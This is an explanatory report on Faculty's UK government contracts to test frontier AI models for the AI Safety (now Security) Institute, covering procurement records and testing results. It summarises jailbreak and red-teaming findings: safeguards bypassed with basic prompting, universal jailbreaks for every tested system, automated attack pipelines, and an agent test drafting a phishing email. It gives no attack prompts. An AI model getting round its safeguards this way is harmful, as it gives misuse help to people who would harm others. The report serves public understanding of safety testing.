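# Faculty's contracts to test frontier AI models for the UK government

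## Who is Faculty, and why did the government hire outside firms to test AI models?

Faculty is a London consultancy that helps companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2023 the UK government began paying it to test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could help people do serious harm. Its customer was a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That body has had four names and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

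Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes founded Faculty in 2014 as the Advanced Skills Initiative, a fellowship programme that retrained science PhDs as commercial data scientists. Fellows spent eight weeks on a project with a company. According to Maddyness, a start-up news site, the consulting business grew out of these companies' requests for bigger and bigger jobs. The firm later traded as ASI Data Science and became Faculty in February 2019. In *hello world* (2019), Faculty's announcement of the new name, Warner reported over 300 completed projects and mentioned a research programme on AI safety. Faculty says on its website that it has more than 300 staff and 250 customers, and that 425 people have graduated from the fellowship.

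Faculty took on political and government work early. Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, hired the firm for the 2016 referendum, and Faculty's political links later led to complaints about its public contracts. It built a tool with the Home Office to detect Islamic State propaganda online. In 2019 Faculty announced that it would review where government departments could adopt AI, and during the pandemic it worked with the NHS on an early warning system for COVID-19. When the government announced Faculty's AI safety work in October 2023, it cited the Home Office and NHS projects (notice reprinted by Dean (2023) in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*).

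Faculty's business is reselling other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advising government and industry on how to use them, according to Jolly (2025) in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*. Faculty does not build frontier models itself.

### Four names in under two years

The body that hired Faculty began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different job. The UK government announced the taskforce's funding on 24 April 2023 in a press release titled *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge volumes of data and can do many kinds of task. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement, and to launch the first pilots within six months. Safety mattered in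 this plan mostly because people would not adopt systems they distrusted. Warner, as Faculty's chief executive, welcomed the funding in the same press release.

Within two months the emphasis had moved toward safety. On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and made safety research a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain was to host that year. On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team inside government to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.

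At the summit in November, ministers turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate AI or be responsible for companies' decisions to release models. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the country's AI capability, stayed in DSIT as policy work. The Institute was also part of DSIT, but its testers were now in a separate team from the people promoting the use of AI.

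Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that its work would not change, although the institute had published tests of biased career advice from language models a year earlier. In a letter to a Commons committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Faculty's work for the institute concerned misuse, which remained central under the narrower remit.

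### What testing a model involves

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) defined an evaluation as an assessment of an advanced AI system's capabilities, using any of several techniques. The cheapest is automated testing, which means putting a fixed set of questions to a model and scoring the answers. AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to large language models (LLMs, the text-generating kind behind ChatGPT) dating from 2021 to 2023, and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. Such scores are broad but shallow. AISI used them to decide where to assign human experts for red-teaming, in which specialists in a field spend time testing what a model can do and trying to break its protections.

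AISI also tested agents, systems that make longer plans and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. METR, a research group formerly called ARC Evals, gave one agent a single instruction, to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one run, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A model that explains a dangerous procedure adds little if a search engine would have given the same explanation, so AISI defined its human uplift evaluations as comparing what bad actors could do with an AI system to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. Doing this well is expensive because it needs a baseline of people working without the model, and some of the early work had no baseline. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity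 firm, broke a cyber-attack down into separate tasks and scored LLMs on each against the performance of experts. AISI reported that a limited number of tasks might become easier or faster for a novice, but acknowledged that this finding rested on the judgement of cyber experts, without a comparison group of people working unaided.

Safeguards are measures a developer builds into a system to stop harmful use, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. AISI described its safeguards work as testing how strong these measures are against diverse threats. A jailbreak is an input that gets round the safeguards, so that a model gives help it should have refused. In a 2025 notice on Contracts Finder, a government register of contracts, AISI used "refusals" for research on how models handle harmful requests and "jailbreaks" for the vulnerabilities that defeat those refusals.

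Faculty's assignments covered two related kinds of testing. An uplift study estimates how much a model could help a malicious user if it answered freely, and a safeguards test shows how hard it is to make the model answer freely. Weak safeguards matter little unless the model could give dangerous help. AISI ruled out from the start calling any system "safe", whatever the results, because the science was young and had virtually no agreed standards.

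### Why the Taskforce bought help

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, less than five months before the summit, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one full-time frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April.

Hiring was slow. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called it the hardest challenge it had faced. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the government could not match the salaries at the leading companies, which also offered prestige and the chance to learn. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure makes the team's growth look large, because a single senior recruit can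 add ten years. The team was still small in February 2024, when AISI had two dozen researchers.

Partners could start sooner, and they brought knowledge of particular fields. The first report named six organisations:

- ARC Evals, which assessed whether models could act and copy themselves without human help
- Trail of Bits, for cybersecurity
- RAND, a non-profit research organisation
- Redwood Research, an AI safety group
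- the Center for AI Safety, which was to help connect the Taskforce with other scientists
- the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders joined on secondment to design tests of social effects

Three more partners followed in the autumn. Advai was to look for vulnerabilities in frontier systems, and Gryphon Scientific was to study LLMs in the life sciences. Faculty was to find out how far LLMs could uplift "a novice bad actor", and how future systems might raise that risk. DSIT published the award notice for this first Faculty contract, Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), on 4 October, four weeks before the summit. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds tools for managing access to them, brought the number of partners to 11 by 30 October, and there were 22 by February 2024. The count includes paid contractors, charities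 and people on loan, so it is a poor guide to how much testing the state was buying.

The deadline also affected what the government bought. It wanted the partners' findings for presentations and roundtables at the summit, and AISI wrote afterwards that the demonstrations there were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to serve as robust evaluation research.

The government hired outside firms because it was short of staff. AI companies already tested their own models, but the Taskforce argued in September 2023 that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, since otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Two months later, DSIT added that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work took place inside the companies that made them. There was no common standard, and neither governments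 nor anyone else outside the companies could verify the results. DSIT argued that a government could test models free of commercial pressure, and that only governments could run tests that drew on secret national security knowledge.

This is a good argument against leaving developers to test themselves, but it helps much less in deciding who else is neutral. The state has ties to developers too. AISI depends on companies for access to their models, and on the day of its 2025 renaming the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to explore the use of AI in public services. The government did set conditions for individuals. Hogarth agreed to divest personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, and the Taskforce promised that all appointments would comply with DSIT's conflict of interest policy. The Taskforce's first progress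 report included no similar promise about its partner organisations' other clients, beyond a general assurance that the Taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of government.

A strict rule would have been hard to keep in 2023, because most people who knew how to test frontier models had learned by working at or with the companies that built them. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their systems before release. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. Faculty's connection is different because it resells OpenAI's models and so has a continuing interest in their sales.

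### What a larger staff changes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built much of what the Taskforce lacked. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its staff now include specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how hostile inputs make models fail. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in safeguards, which is close to the work it once did with Faculty. The government pledged a further £120 million in October 2026, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

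AISI kept hiring contractors as it grew, although it no longer needed them to stand in for a missing research team, as it had in 2023. In October 2024 it awarded Faculty a contract to map how attackers could get at selected closed-source AI systems and what safeguards stood in their way. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024) described the chosen partner as a "significant strategic collaborator" of AISI's Safeguards team, which would use the results in its models of system security. PublicTechnology reported that AISI also had a deal that year, worth nearly £500,000, with Pattern Labs for work on new attacks and defences against them. A third supplier, Smarter Society, took on the administration of an AISI evaluation fund.

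Under the 2024 contract, Faculty supplied one part of a study that civil servants had designed. A department with a Safeguards team can specify such work in detail and judge its quality, which would have been hard for one researcher to do in June 2023.

These purchases are two years old, however, and are weak evidence of how much outside help AISI needs today. It probably still needs some. AISI said in February 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and no institute can keep a permanent specialist for every kind of threat. Money also cannot solve every recruitment problem. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures, and security clearance rules that can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified work. Faculty no longer depends on the state for this kind of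 business. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Faculty, by then owned by the consulting group Accenture, would lead an evaluation programme inside Anthropic.

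## What contracts did Faculty win, and what were they worth?

Between September 2023 and December 2024, DSIT gave Faculty four contracts to work for the Taskforce and AISI. The three with published prices total £1,840,430. This is a minimum, because DSIT withheld the price of the fourth.

DSIT announced the 2023 contract on two public registers, Find a Tender and Contracts Finder (2023). The January and November 2024 contracts each have their own notice on Contracts Finder (2024). The evidence for the December 2024 contract is a heavily redacted order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024).

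| Dates | Value | Stated purpose | Award method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research services, linked to "a unique capability Faculty have" | Direct award |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Multi-modal models, a jailbreaking pipeline, "bio data obfuscation" and spear-phishing | Direct award |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | Mapping attacks on closed-source AI systems, and the safeguards against them | Call-off from RM6200 |
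| Order dated 20 December 2024, for three months with an option of three more | Redacted | Redacted on the order form | Call-off from RM6200 |

A direct award is a contract given to one supplier without a competition. A call-off is an order under a standing purchasing arrangement, in this case RM6200, which the government uses to buy AI services. Multi-modal models handle images or sound as well as text. Spear-phishing means sending a fraudulent message tailored to its target.

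The two direct awards come to £1,541,800, or 84% of the published total. All these figures are values at the time of award, so the amounts DSIT finally paid may differ. AISI's contracts sometimes grew in value after they were awarded. According to Contracts Finder (2024), DSIT hired Pattern Labs, a security firm, for £195,434 in January 2024 and by April had raised the contract's value by half, to £293,151. Faculty's notices show no such increase.

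Dividing each contract's price by its length in calendar days gives about £8,100 a day for the 2023 contract, £11,500 for January 2024 and £2,100 for November 2024. The drop doesn't show that competition saved money, because these are not day rates. The notices don't give the number of staff, the time they worked or the computing costs, and the amount of work also changed. The January 2024 contract covered four subjects in 92 days, or roughly £2,900 a day per subject if Faculty split the money evenly, which is not far above the £2,100 a day for the single mapping study in November.

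### Duplicates and gaps in the records

The January 2024 contract almost certainly appears on two registers, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. On 16 January 2024 DSIT published notice 001393-2024 on Find a Tender (2024) under the title "1054475", which is the price in pounds. The notice matches the Contracts Finder award in its value, supplier, publication date and four subjects. Counting both would inflate the total to £2,894,905.

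Both forms contain errors. The buyer on one is the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, which the government had broken up eleven months earlier. The other classes the research as "Works", a category meant for construction. The dates also differ. One register gives an award date of 1 January, and the other gives a contract date of 16 January, five days after the contract's start date. DSIT often entered the day of publication as the contract date on AISI notices that year, so the parties probably didn't sign on 16 January.

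DSIT published two notices for the November 2024 contract, replacing one with the other on the same day. Both list an award of £298,630, but the top of the value range is £600,000 in the withdrawn version on Contracts Finder (2024) and £900,000 in the current one. DSIT did not explain the change. Neither maximum is evidence of what Faculty earned. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists estimated first-year charges of £298,630, no reimbursable expenses and no option to extend.

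That form also lists two key subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group Ltd and Tulpa Limited, but does not give their tasks or their share of the money. DSIT has published a subcontracting share for another AISI supplier, the consultancy Deloitte. About 9% of Deloitte's £950,000 contract was likely to go to subcontractors for laboratory studies, according to Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025).

The December 2024 order is harder to identify because DSIT blacked out its reference, subject, price, start date and end date. It cited sections 43 and 40 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protect commercial interests and personal information respectively. Section 40 is a strange reason to withhold the dates of a company's contract. DSIT also used it to hide Faculty's company registration number, which it had printed in its own public notices. DSIT blacked out the reference to the purchasing system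 too, but "RM 6200" is still legible in the footer. The form lists DSIT as the buyer, and only a clause on intellectual property makes it clear that the work was for AISI.

Some of the payment terms are unredacted. Faculty was to bill monthly based on a rate card, report weekly and use no key subcontractors. It would pay for computing power up to a cap, and DSIT would reimburse anything beyond that. The cap is redacted, so even someone who knew the price could not be sure of the final cost.

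Searches of both registers found no award notice for this order. One may still exist or be published late. In October 2024, for example, DSIT awarded the contract to run AISI's evaluation fund, but it didn't publish the notice on Contracts Finder until almost a year later.

Two AISI contracts from 2024 that could be mistaken for Faculty's went to other firms. DSIT chose the consultancy Capgemini as AISI's "Strategic Business Partner", for £1,875,000, on 19 December 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Faculty's order is dated one day later. In July 2024, Deloitte won "LLM Bio Benchmarking", a £400,000 contract for automated tests of models' chemistry and biology skills. Four firms bid for it, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Searches turned up no AISI award to Faculty in 2025 or 2026.

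### Why DSIT held no competition at first

For both direct awards, DSIT relied on regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, an exception for services that only one supplier can provide because "competition is absent for technical reasons". The regulation, *Use of the negotiated procedure without prior publication*, also requires that there be no reasonable alternative or substitute, and that the buyer has not caused the lack of competition by artificially narrowing its requirements, for example by writing a specification around one firm.

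DSIT published very little to show that Faculty's work met this test. It wrote in the 2023 notice on Find a Tender that the services "can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons", but did not describe the "unique capability" or mention any alternatives it had considered. It gave price as the award criterion but recorded only one tender, so it had no other bid to compare. DSIT may have a fuller justification that it has not published.

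DSIT used the same sentence for Faculty's January 2024 contract. It also used it, with another name put in, for at least four other AISI suppliers that winter and spring:

- Trail of Bits, in Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024)
- FutureHouse, a US science research organisation, on Find a Tender (2024)
- Gryphon Scientific, in Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024)
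- Turing Innovations, a company based at the British Library in London, in Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024)

A stock sentence is poor evidence that DSIT looked hard for an alternative to any of these suppliers. However, they did different jobs, and several may well have had no close rivals in a field this new.

DSIT maintained that only Faculty could supply the January 2024 contract's work on four subjects, including jailbreaking. AISI's other purchases give a more specific reason to doubt this. In the same three months, DSIT hired Trail of Bits to evaluate safety guardrails, Turing Innovations for red-teaming with human experts, and Pattern Labs for cyber evaluation and "safeguarding analysis". Other firms could therefore do work of this general kind, but whether any of them could have replaced Faculty depends on technical details that DSIT left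 out of the notices.

Putting four subjects into one contract may itself have reduced the number of suitable suppliers, since a firm that is good at testing spear-phishing may know nothing about biology. Faculty had already spent two months working for the Taskforce, and a newcomer would have needed time to catch up. That supports DSIT's case, but it doesn't show that Faculty was the only possible supplier.

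The summit looks like a better explanation for the 2023 award. The contract ended the day after the summit closed, and DSIT linked to the summit's web page in its Contracts Finder notice. DSIT did not cite the regulations' separate exception for extreme urgency. That exception covers only urgency that the buyer did not cause and that arose from events it could not foresee. DSIT would have struggled to meet those conditions, because the government had called the summit itself.

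DSIT also contradicted itself on both of Faculty's Find a Tender notices. It ticked a box stating that the purchase fell outside the scope of the regulations, but then justified the purchase under regulation 32, an exception it would need only if the regulations applied.

DSIT probably ticked this box out of habit, since it ticked the same one for routine call-offs. It could perhaps have justified the choice by arguing that Faculty's research was for wider benefit, but it did not. According to *Scope, definitions and general principles* (2016), the EU procurement directive on which the UK rules were based covers research services only if the buyer pays the whole cost and keeps the benefits exclusively for its own use. By October 2025 officials were using the right box, at least for a £63,543 review of AISI's risk assessment methods by the French organisation SaferAI (Find a Tender, 2025).

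### The move to call-offs

By the summer of 2024 AISI was buying much of its outside testing through RM6200 and similar systems. Suppliers register, and a department then runs a small competition among them or buys directly from one. A contract labelled a "call-off" may therefore have been awarded without any other supplier having a chance to bid.

Faculty appears to have won its November 2024 contract through competition. DSIT set a closing date of 16 September, a month before the award, and referred to a "tendered requirement" in the withdrawn notice. The order form makes Faculty's tender part of the contract. DSIT did not publish the number of bidders, so the strength of the competition is unknown.

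The December 2024 order has fewer signs of a competition. Its list of contract documents omits the schedule for the supplier's tender, and the form has no social value commitment, which in the November contract came from the tender. DSIT may have bought directly from Faculty, but these omissions are only a hint. The award notice, which would normally show whether there was a competition, is missing.

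Other call-offs drew competing bids. Two suppliers bid to run a laboratory trial of whether LLMs help non-experts with biology tasks, which Imperial College Projects won for £210,281, according to Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). Eighteen suppliers bid in 2025 to become AISI's research partner on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of models. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records that quality counted for 70% of the score in that contest and price for 20%. In early 2024 there was supposedly only one possible supplier for each job, but 18 months later some jobs had many bidders. This does not prove that the earlier claims were false, because the market had grown and the work was different.

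DSIT continued to make direct awards. In April 2025 it chose Mila, a Canadian AI institute, to recruit experts for a report chaired by Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio. Officials explained the choice on Find a Tender, citing Mila's concentration of deep learning researchers and writing that Bengio had tailored the organisation to complement his research. The notices for Faculty's contracts contain no such explanation.

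### Faculty beside AISI's other suppliers

In early 2024 Faculty's contract was far larger than the other direct awards AISI was making.

| Supplier | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | £1,054,475 | Four subjects, from multi-modal models to spear-phishing |
| Pattern Labs | £293,151 | Cyber evaluation and safeguards analysis |
| Gryphon Scientific | £267,618 | Research for AISI's safety programmes |
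| Trail of Bits | £255,600 | Evaluation of safety guardrails |
| FutureHouse | £235,084 | Biology tests for models equipped with tools |
| Turing Innovations | £160,750 | Red-teaming with human experts |

The other five contracts together were worth £1.21 million, not much more than Faculty's alone. Faculty's contract was larger than the others mostly because it covered four subjects. It averaged about £264,000 per subject, well within the range of what the other firms received, though DSIT published no breakdown and one subject may have taken most of the money.

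Later awards were often bigger. Contracts Finder (2024) lists Pattern Labs' September 2024 call-off contract at £459,875 for up to nine months, a value PublicTechnology rounded up to £500,000. With the earlier direct award, the firm's published total is £753,026, well under half of Faculty's.

Smarter Society's contract to run the evaluation fund was worth £2.3 million. It is a poor comparison for Faculty's contracts because much of that money may have been for the outside developers whose tests AISI wanted to buy. Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research group, won the cyber and autonomy contract against 17 other bidders. DSIT valued that contract at £5 million, up from its initial estimate of £2.5 million. Faculty's published total is 37% of that £5 million.

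Some of AISI's largest purchases supported model testing or were for other work. Amber Labs won £4.9 million for strategy services, according to Find a Tender's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025). Frontier Economics, a consultancy, won £3 million over two years for research and analysis, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, won £5 million to find and pay participants. AISI planned about 20 uplift studies averaging 200 people each, and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants, according to Find a Tender (2025). Among the firms that tested models, Faculty was probably AISI's biggest contractor in early 2024 and a mid-sized one by the time of the Rethink Priorities award.

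Faculty's government business is many times larger than its work for AISI. In January 2025 the Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reported that Faculty had at least £26.6 million in government contracts, including work for the NHS and the education, health and culture departments. The published AISI contracts are worth about 7% of that. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* reported about £45 million in public sector contracts over three years. The two totals may cover different periods and buyers.

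Faculty has since won more government work outside AISI. In August 2025 it won £1.5 million for trials of AI to support the government's "EU Reset" (Contracts Finder, 2025), and in September it won £600,000 from the Home Office (Contracts Finder, 2025). In January 2026 it won £4.5 million for AI pilots at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (Contracts Finder, 2026). These three awards total £6.6 million, more than three times the published value of all its work for AISI.

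## What did Faculty test, and what was found?

The government has published one finding that it credits to work with Faculty. The finding, a single paragraph in an AISI paper from February 2024, concerns how easily people could get round a language model's safeguards. Most public information about Faculty's tasks comes from a government announcement and procurement notices, some of which give only a title.

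### Could a model help a novice?

Faculty's first job, in autumn 2023, was to study how much present and future LLMs could help a novice bad actor. Experts need little help from a chatbot, but lack of skill stops many other people who might attempt something dangerous. If a model can bring beginners part of the way to an expert's level, more people become able to do serious harm. A government that knows how fast this help is improving has time to prepare for it.

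The announcement that Dean reprinted describes the autumn contracts with Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific together as covering human capabilities in specialised fields and "risks around current safeguards". It does not mention a specific field, such as biology or hacking, or a method. Faculty had two weeks of its two-month contract left on 20 October, when IT Security Guru published *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). Two months is a short time to recruit volunteers and compare those who have a model with those who don't, so Faculty may have relied on expert judgement instead.

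The Frontier AI Taskforce planned 10-minute demonstrations for the summit, covering misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute published four findings on misuse from research done before the summit and credited them to different groups.

| Finding | Who AISI credited |
|---|---|
| LLMs may make novices more capable | Trail of Bits |
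| LLMs may coach users, which web search cannot do | No partner named |
| Users can easily bypass LLM safeguards | Faculty |
| Future models will probably be much more capable | AISI's own researchers |

The first and last findings come closest to the question the Taskforce had set Faculty, but AISI credited neither to Faculty. Trail of Bits did the study of novices and cyber-attacks. It had its own £406,100 contract, concluded on 18 September 2023, according to Find a Tender. AISI may have used Faculty's work on novices without naming the firm, for example in the finding on coaching. That finding was that web search and LLMs in many cases gave users broadly the same information. LLMs sometimes did better by helping users fix specific problems, but they were also wrong so often that they could leave a novice worse off.

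Later studies have found much larger effects. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a test in which non-experts wrote virology laboratory protocols. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited bioscience training performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with help from LLMs.

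### The safeguards finding

AISI worked with Faculty to test a range of methods for getting past safeguards. Basic prompting immediately got users help with a dual-use task, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and AISI judged that relatively low-skilled people could use them. In some cases, the safeguards did not trigger when testers looked for harmful information without using any of these methods.

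The result almost certainly comes from Faculty's first contract, because AISI said the research was done before the summit. The second contract, which included a "jailbreaking pipeline", was only four weeks old when AISI published.

One success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, so this is good evidence that at least one LLM of 2023 had weak protections. AISI concluded more broadly that LLM safeguards "can be easily bypassed", but it gave too little detail to establish that for models in general. It did not name the models or say how many it had tested. It also did not give the number of trials or the success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether a method worked every time or only once after many failures.

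The times are also hard to interpret, because AISI did not explain why testers would spend two hours on a more elaborate method if basic prompting worked at once. They may have needed the harder methods for better-defended models or more dangerous requests, or they may have wanted a method that worked reliably.

AISI also did not report whether the help was any good, and a model can comply with a request but give wrong instructions. It is unclear whether the model should have refused, since a dual-use task can by definition be done for legitimate reasons. The claim about low-skilled people looks like a judgement, because AISI described no test in which such people tried the methods.

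AISI warned that the summit demonstrations were not robust evaluation research. That warning probably applies to this result too, although AISI did not say whether the result was shown at the summit.

### Why AISI withheld the details

In February 2024, AISI's policy was to keep its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could copy a jailbreak that worked. AISI aimed to publish a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

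These are good reasons to withhold the prompts and, until the developer has fixed the weakness, the name of the model. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of trials or the success rate, which would help neither a developer nor an attacker. AISI's later practice supports this distinction. In its trends report, AISI still withheld the details of high-risk tasks and the names of the models in its safeguards tests, but it disclosed that it normally ran each task 10 times per model and reported how long its experts took to break each system.

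The AI Security Institute (AISI) now names models in some of its work, such as a September 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed among its Red Team's publications. But according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the New York Times agreed not to identify a chatbot that had given AISI's testers instructions for making a biological weapon.

### Four titles from early 2024

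For the second contract, DSIT published four titles but nothing about the methods, the models or what Faculty was to deliver. Readers can only guess from the titles what the government wanted to learn.

"Multi modal models" could refer to two problems. Images might make a model more useful to a novice, or safeguards designed for text might miss a dangerous request in another form. AISI later studied the first problem and found that in mid-2025, models outperformed experts for the first time at solving laboratory problems from pictures and text.

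A "jailbreaking pipeline" is probably software that runs a series of attacks automatically. It would let AISI run the same attacks on each new model and compare the results, which is difficult when every test depends on one expert's ingenuity. AISI's red team now automates some of its attacks. The Star describes the team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of questions and prompts until its safeguards failed. There is no public evidence that this tool came from Faculty's work.

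"Bio data obfuscation" is the least clear title. Obfuscation means disguising something, so Faculty may have studied how to hide hazardous biological data from a model, or tested whether safeguards recognise a disguised request for dangerous biological information. AISI later worked on a defence similar to the first possibility. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a study with AISI and the research group EleutherAI in which researchers filtered harmful material out of a model's training data. Stephen Casper of AISI, a co-author, said the model then had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training. The university did not list Faculty among the institutions involved, and any link to the 2024 contract is a guess.

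The spear-phishing title is easier to understand. Criminals need time to research a target and write a convincing message, and a model might do both quickly. Searches found no published results from this strand or the other three.

### Mapping closed systems

DSIT described the November 2024 contract more fully. AISI was building threat models, which are structured accounts of how attackers might defeat a system's defences, and it wanted a partner to supply information for them. The risk it had in mind was people using a model to help with crime or "otherwise undesirable behaviour". According to Contracts Finder, Faculty was to map three things for selected closed-source systems, whose developers keep the underlying model private:

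- attack surfaces, the points at which an outsider can reach or influence the system
- attack vectors, the routes an attacker could take
- the safeguards already in place

According to the withdrawn version of the notice on Contracts Finder, the supplier would also enrich AISI's "taxonomies of safeguards and attacks", meaning its lists of known types of each.

Such a map helps a government decide what to test. A commercial chatbot can have several defences, including training to refuse, separate programs that monitor conversations, and bans on suspicious accounts. If AISI tested only the model's refusals, it could badly misjudge how safe the whole system was.

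Faculty was probably cataloguing attacks more than inventing them. DSIT's order form is titled "AISI Safeguard Survey Partner", and AISI had already hired Pattern Labs to devise new attacks. According to PublicTechnology, Pattern Labs was also to assemble sets of requests that models should refuse. Jailbreaks that AISI discovered in this period are therefore poor evidence of what Faculty achieved.

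DSIT did not name the systems Faculty was to map, or say whether their developers would cooperate. Without that cooperation, Faculty might not have been able to map every defence. By September 2025 the AI Security Institute was receiving non-public tools and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI, but nothing published shows that Faculty had similar access a year earlier.

The subject of the December 2024 order is secret. The order provides for computing costs, which suggests that Faculty was running models or experiments, not just reviewing documents. Under its unredacted terms, AISI owns the intellectual property. Faculty must tell AISI before reusing it, and AISI can refuse if it has a reasonable justification. The order may therefore have produced work that Faculty is not free to publish.

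### How safeguards have changed since

The February 2024 finding applies to models from 2023, and the best safeguards are now much harder to break. Companies have added new training methods and real-time monitoring, and they put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

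AISI measures the change by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. It compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. In 2023, AISI thought a low-skilled person could get past a model's safeguards with methods that took a couple of hours. The comparison with 2023 is rough because AISI did not say what counted as success in the work with Faculty.

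AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and protection is very uneven. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability was barely correlated with how well it was protected (R² = 0.097). AISI also found that some systems still answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, much as it had reported with Faculty two years earlier.

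Automation may make hours of expert effort a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack in dollars rather than hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported costs ranging from $58 to more than $14,000 across frontier models, assuming an attacker who makes little effort.

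The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also made its testing more systematic. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year, describes three tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If they find something worrying, AISI spends one or two weeks on closer work, including new attack strategies. The most serious cases can get several weeks of expert red-teaming or a human uplift study. AISI also reported developing baselines for all its tests. It sometimes breaks safeguards to see what a model can do, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer.

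### Later work by Faculty

Searches found no AISI publication after February 2024 that credits Faculty. AISI's Red Team lists 14 publications between February 2025 and November 2026, and none mentions Faculty in its title or summary, though some may do so in their acknowledgements. Faculty's mapping work may well have informed AISI's 2025 papers on evaluating safeguards, but AISI has not said so.

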